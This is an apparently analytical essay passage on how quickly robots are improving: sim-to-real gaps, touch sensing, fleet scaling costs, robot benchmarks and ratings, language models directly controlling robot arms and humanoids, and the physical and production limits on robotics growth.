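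Xiao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by building the same task in a simulator and on a real table. The robot had to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three coding agents they tested solved it in simulation, two of them within about two hours. On the real table, where friction and the robot's movements varied between trials, two of the three failed.

A simulated robot also needs some help to start learning, because if it moves at random it may never hit a nail with a hammer. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated robot learned to hammer only when researchers gave it points for intermediate steps, and training took 50 hours. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and its technique was less awkward.

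Newer work tries to check the simulator. *RESET (2026)* rebuilds a scene from one real demonstration and compares the rebuilt version with the recording before practice begins. Trial and error then happens in simulation, which saves the real robot hours of wear.

### Touch and the limits of robot hands

Brooks argues that most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. He says learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text partly because engineers had already found ways to record and transmit each of them in a form people could understand. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need to follow speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

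A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she needed four times as long and fumbled repeatedly, though she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. A video of her first attempt would not capture the sensations that guided her movements.

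The experiment is good evidence that touch makes people quicker and surer. It doesn't show that a robot needs touch, because the woman still lit the match, even though she had no practice at working without feeling. GEN-1's results also suggest that a robot can do more without a human sense of touch than Brooks's argument implies. People wearing Generalist's pincers can feel resistance, so their movements may reflect touch even where the recording contains no touch data.

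But Brooks was discussing whether a humanoid can do any manual task a person can, and folding boxes with pincers is far from that. He mentions a set of challenges that includes hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and a robot cleaning peanut butter off its own hand. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

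Adding touch sensors would create a durability problem. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that some companies have packed thousands of sensors into one robotic fingertip, but none of them can withstand heavy use. Some robot hands have as many joints as a human hand, but none matches its combination of flexibility, strength, sensitivity and reliability. A sensor that wears out after a few weeks of practice makes each attempt more expensive, and its readings may change as it ages.

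Newman adds that a robot needs more than dexterity. A household robot has to know where the supplies are, and whether an elderly person's uneven step is normal or the start of a fall. It also has to change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. Language models help with some of this. Newman warns against judging progress from videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

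### A thousand robots and a thousand agents

Running another copy of an agent takes only compute, which the developer can stop renting when the work is done, but someone has to build each additional robot, find space for it, install it and repair it.

Robots and proof-writing agents differ less in attempts per day than one might expect. Suppose 1,000 robots each work as fast as the AutoEval station, which checks and resets automatically, and 1,000 agents each write short proofs of 2,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second. Lean takes ten seconds to check each proof in this example.

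| | 1,000 robots | 1,000 proof-writing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 173 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Attempts per day | 500,000 | 2,880,000 |
| Calls for human help per day | 3,000 | Almost none |
| Human work to set up new tasks | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | Little, if the statements exist |

The agents make about six times as many attempts as the robots. If their proofs were 16,000 tokens long, they would be no faster than the robots. DeepSeek used 5.3 million attempts to train R1-Zero. A fleet of 1,000 robots could make that many in 11 days, while a single robot would need 29 years.

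So a large fleet could practise on a useful scale, but its attempts would be much less varied. DeepSeek's software could give the model a new question at any time, whereas the robots would spend those 11 days on the same 1,000 table-top tasks unless people rearranged the tables. If the check and reset weren't automatic, the fleet would also need about 1,000 people on each shift, and at the rate of the OpenVLA evaluation it would make at most 200,000 attempts in eight hours.

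Software agents and robots differ most in going from 1,000 to 10,000. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for a few days and could then use the chips for something else. It Can Think estimates that 1,000 robots working for a year would cost a billion dollars, or a million dollars per robot. Most of that can't be the price of the arms. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* says that a complete kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. Cheaper arms have made it much easier to start collecting data, but people still have to make the data varied and keep the robots running.

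Like agents, robots can pass on what one learns to all the others. Xiao and colleagues tested this with up to eight robots, each with its own coding agent, that tried different training methods and copied the ones that worked. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to learn the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. That is a 2.5-fold speedup, or 31% of the eightfold speedup that perfect scaling would give. For the pins, the time fell from just over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

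The robots in the larger group were idle more of the time because the agents spent longer reading about one another's work. The total tokens needed to reach a successful policy also rose much faster than the time needed fell. A fleet therefore has the coordination overhead of a group of agents as well as the cost of the machines.

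## How well robots perform and how fast they are improving

Robots already do useful work where the task varies little and people have arranged the surroundings to suit the robot. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. For each task, they rated the best robot of any shape that acts without human control. The table gives nine of their ratings.

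| Task | Stage | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Inspecting seabeds and cables | Commercial use | Several years of paid work |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Real deliveries in small areas of a few cities |
| Folding laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items |
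| Sorting packages | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accuracy over an hour |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits | Parts of the job, never all of it |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Serious limits | Only ports that are easy to reach |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single steps, with ingredients cut by people |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Placing planks while a person drove the screws |

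Robots are better at moving around than at handling things, because small errors matter less when moving. Self-driving cars are the most successful example. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots generally struggle in unstructured surroundings, and self-driving cars are the exception.

Rivière and Denain consider robots' difficulty with new objects and places the main obstacle to wider use. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. But those towels were simple and uniform, while a household robot has to fold whatever is in the basket. Few companies had shown that their robots could do a task with unfamiliar objects or in an unfamiliar building, and the main exceptions involved folding laundry and tidying bedrooms.

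Most robots were also 3 to 10 times slower than people, though working longer hours makes up for some of that. In a 20-hour day, a robot does almost seven hours of a person's work if it is three times slower, and two hours if it is ten times slower.

### What demonstration videos leave out

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. However, its robot succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average, according to Rivière and Denain. In the company's videos, the robot turned the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks.

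Videos can also hide how slow a robot is or how much help it gets. Some companies speed up footage as much as tenfold, and at least one plant-watering robot appears to have had a human operator. In the furniture demonstration, the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

Even an unedited video usually shows too few attempts to measure how reliably a robot succeeds. A robot that fails one time in four will still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so a company that films a few dozen runs of ten attempts will probably get a perfect one. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a 90% success rate over 70 attempts is consistent with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 attempts, the range narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%.

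A good test also needs scenes the robot has not trained on. Otherwise, a high score may only mean it has memorized the room. The test should record speed, partial progress and the reason for each failure, because a single pass-or-fail result can hide a mistake. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a robot put every plastic bottle in a bin, as instructed, but then put an orange in too.

Testers should vary the wording and length of the task too. NVIDIA found that vague instructions consistently led to failure, and that no robot policy completed more than four complex steps in a row. Errors compound over a long task, as they do in a long proof.

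### A robot that attempts unfamiliar tasks

Two months after the Epoch AI review, Physical Intelligence released a model that made some progress on transfer. *π0.7* (2026) describes how this single model can control several kinds of robot. Its training data included failed and clumsy attempts, which normally teach a robot bad habits. The company avoided this by labelling recordings with their speed, quality and any mistakes. The model learned what both good and poor work look like, and its operators then asked for the highest quality and no mistakes.

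In one test, π0.7 had to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. None of its training data showed those arms folding laundry. Ten expert operators, who had folded shirts by remote control with a smaller robot, tried the same task with the heavy arms for the first time. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the model in 80%. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had usually tilted the gripper.

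Longer unfamiliar tasks were harder. When the company asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot did only part of the job, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a second model on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the task without a person guiding it.

Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. The company admits it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar in such a large dataset. For instance, after a long search, it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. The results still show more transfer than Rivière and Denain found for most tasks. However, a household robot that fails one new task in four would need a lot of supervision.

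### How a language model moves a robot

π0.7 is a specialised robot model, but general language models can control robots too. The simplest method is a loop. Software sends the model a camera image and the position of the gripper. The model writes a few numbers that specify where the gripper should go next, and ordinary control software works out how to turn each joint. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the loop starts again.

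The model can also work at other levels. It can set the force of each motor, write a program that controls the robot, or train a small policy by reinforcement learning. Or it can supervise a robot model that someone else has trained, by giving it instructions and correcting its proposed movements.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) compared these methods. When language models directed a simulated arm themselves, the best completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when supervising a trained robot model, but usually worse than that model alone, because they overruled good movements. The strongest language models sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that the robot model could never complete.

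Part of the difficulty was locating objects. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could place on the image to get the identity and distance of the object at that point. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. When Grok 4.1 Fast controlled a real robot dog, it detected its target's reflection in a glass door and made the robot charge at the door until someone stopped it.

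The language models were also 200 to 400 times too slow to balance a humanoid, which takes about 83 commands a second. They could give one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated their commands. A real humanoid can't pause in the middle of a fall, though a stationary arm can usually wait for its next command.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was much better at direct control. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the model briefly led a robot benchmark, ahead of specialised models, by choosing exact gripper positions. It still had to stop for seconds at a time to think.

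Astra's results also depended on the method. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka with a two-armed robot. Astra chose the right object and handled it successfully in 90% of attempts when it worked from images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Astra's success rate was 25%, even on an easier test, when it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements using only a written description of the scene. Each attempt with images cost about $5.

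### The Robot Intelligence Index

The company Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating, the Robot Intelligence Index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of getting the higher score on the same benchmark. If two policies have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the odds that A outscores B are

$$10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}.$$

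Chess ratings use the same scale. Two players' ratings can be compared even if they have never played each other, as long as both have played some of the same opponents.

Playground measures progress against π0, which was the best policy in the index in October 2024 and has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, has a rating of 2,051. The difference of about 800 points makes it roughly a 100-to-1 favorite over π0. The leading policy's odds of beating π0 rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months.

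General language models now hold the top two places, and nine of the top ten policies are less than three months old. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days, a fivefold gain in odds and more than half of the three-month rise in points. Specialised robot models kept improving at their earlier, slower pace. Playground's estimate that the odds now double every five weeks therefore depends heavily on two releases, and one winter without similar gains could change it.

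A ninefold gain in odds can come from a much smaller gain in success. If one policy completed 52% of the tasks on every benchmark and another completed 50%, the first would win every comparison but be only slightly more useful. The share of tasks that a robot can do reliably is easier to interpret. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best policy for each task reached at least 80% success on 25% of tasks in August and 43% in November. That share had risen by only eight percentage points in the year before.

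Playground also treats the two kinds of progress differently in its own forecast. The top language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. If the recent pace lasts another year, Playground expects it to complete nine in ten. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter. The rise to nine in ten would multiply the odds of success by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1, while doubling every five weeks would multiply the odds of outscoring a rival by more than 1,300 over the same year.

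For now, the model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens to complete each hard task, including failed attempts. It succeeds once in ten attempts, so each attempt takes about three minutes and costs $11.50, or about $230 for each hour the model controls the robot. Playground expects the cost per completed task to fall to about $12 if the model stops failing, even if attempts get no cheaper.

Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it gains from public interest in its rankings. The tests behind such rankings also vary in quality. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few that keep adding new policies, which makes it hard to tell who is making the most progress.

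### What the separate benchmarks show

Success rates on individual benchmarks were very low until recently. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. A non-profit foundation runs it without commercial sponsors. Some of the tasks test memory, such as one where the robot must remember an object that has disappeared on a conveyor belt and pick out a matching one. On August 4, the best policy had a success rate of 14.88% on the simulated tasks (*XPolicyLab*, 2026). In a separate contest on simulated household tasks, the best entry in November 2025 fully completed 12.4% of the held-out tests (Stanford, *Challenge Leaderboard*).

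π0 is also an easy opponent by now. On a leaderboard from NVIDIA, it succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts in one group of tests and in 1 of 220 in another. Odds of 100 to 1 against such a policy don't require a high success rate. NVIDIA reports that its simulated test ranks policies much as a real-robot benchmark does, but agreement about the order doesn't mean that the success rates would be the same on real robots.

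The best evidence of fast progress comes from repeated tests on real machines. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from the robotics company XDOF, which had language models control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. Chance alone would rarely move a result based on 480 attempts by more than about five points, so the improvement is almost certainly real. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

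XDOF's tasks include bending cloth, using tools and coordinating two arms, so they cover much of what simulators reproduce badly. But they all take place at a fixed workstation. The 41.2% is also an average, and a customer who wants one job done needs the rate for that job.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid and found their skills uneven. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

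The piano and the abacus stay in place, so a model with good spatial judgement can work out where to press. A dish or a sock moves when the robot touches it, and the robot has to grip, carry and release it. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and the same robot would look much worse on a test with more laundry.

### Comparing robots with mathematics and code

The claim that mathematics and programming advance before physical work could refer to AI's current ability or its rate of improvement. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, used time horizons to compare both across several fields. In mathematics, science questions and programming, time horizons were roughly one to several hours and doubled every two to six months. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months.

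Playground's article, by contrast, has the heading "Robot skill is now outrunning coding skill". The evidence is a comparison of 21 language models, in which those with better scores on 13 coding benchmarks usually controlled robots better too (rank correlation 0.81). Playground fitted a line to the models released before October and found that the newest leaders were well above it. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher.

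These two models are therefore unusually good at robotics for models that code as well as they do. This doesn't mean that robotics is improving faster than programming, because Playground expresses coding skill as an average percentile, which can't exceed 100, while the robot rating has no upper limit. The percentile rose from 79 for GPT-6 Astra to 86 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but a model already near the top can become much better at programming while its percentile barely moves.

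METR's time horizon measures how long a job a model can do, and Playground's index measures how often one robot policy beats another, so the two are not comparable. A better comparison would come from timing skilled people on each robot task and estimating a time horizon for robots the way METR does for models.

Most people can spread out a T-shirt or tie a simple knot in under half a minute. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at less than half of XDOF's tasks, which include these two. On checkable computer tasks, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than 3,000 times as long as half a minute. This comparison is rough because human time is a poor guide to how hard a movement is. People tie knots quickly only because their hands are so capable. Even so, the gap is so large that a different choice of tasks would be unlikely to reverse it.

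The evidence on how fast robots are improving is less clear. For most of the past two years, the number of tasks robots could complete reliably rose slowly, which fits the claim that physical work lags. Since September, robot control has improved quickly enough that it may be keeping pace with programming, but three months of results from a few models are too little to establish a new trend.

AI models' progress in coding may be helping robots improve. Anthropic reports that when it repeated an experiment in which teams of people had programmed a robot dog, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks people had completed. It still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely. But better coding can't explain all of the recent gains. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.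 Playground suspects that some developers now train their models specifically to control robots, though it can't confirm this from public results.

### How long the gap could last

If software has been the main obstacle, robots could catch up quickly, because better models can run on existing machines. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) observes that robotics companies have mostly trained their own models on their own data, and have used general models only for simpler jobs such as understanding commands. On that view, robotics has missed much of the recent progress in AI and could now gain it all at once. The results since September fit this view.

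One way to test the argument is to have people operate the robots by remote control. If a skilled person can do a job this way, the robot's body is good enough for that job and only the software is missing. In the shirt-folding test, people succeeded about 80% of the time with arms they had never used before, so those arms can fold shirts. The same test with a dishwasher or a tangled cable would show how much a better model could improve performance without new hardware.

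Researchers disagree about whether general models will take over the control of robots. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might handle both a robot's reasoning and its movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted it, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depends on a distant data centre also needs a way to stay safe when the connection fails. A large model could still plan the work while a small, fast one controls the joints.

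Other limits have little to do with intelligence. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for at most two hours on a battery. The most sensitive robot fingertips still wear out under heavy use. Higher reliability also takes more testing to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts, a company needs about 300 attempts without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in ten thousand, the company needs about 30,000, and it may have to start again after each change to the model.

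Production is another limit, because each robot has to be built. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argue that this limit could weaken because robots can help build more robots. They expect AI to start by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the number of robot-run factories could double about once a year with current technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

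A million capable robots would become about a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, or in fifty years if it doubled every five. Both figures assume that robots can do nearly all the work of making more robots, including mining, making chips and repairing the factory. If robots could do 95% of that work and people did the rest, the same number of people could produce 20 times as much as before. Further growth would then require more people or more capable robots.

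The first stage of the argument doesn't depend on capable robots. An AI system that can plan a factory and guide inexperienced workers through each step could increase production while robots still struggle with laundry. These workers would help build the robots that later replace them, so robots' limited skills would delay growth in their numbers less than it seems. But the workers would still have to pour concrete and wait for parts, so even with perfect instructions, a new factory would take months or years to build.
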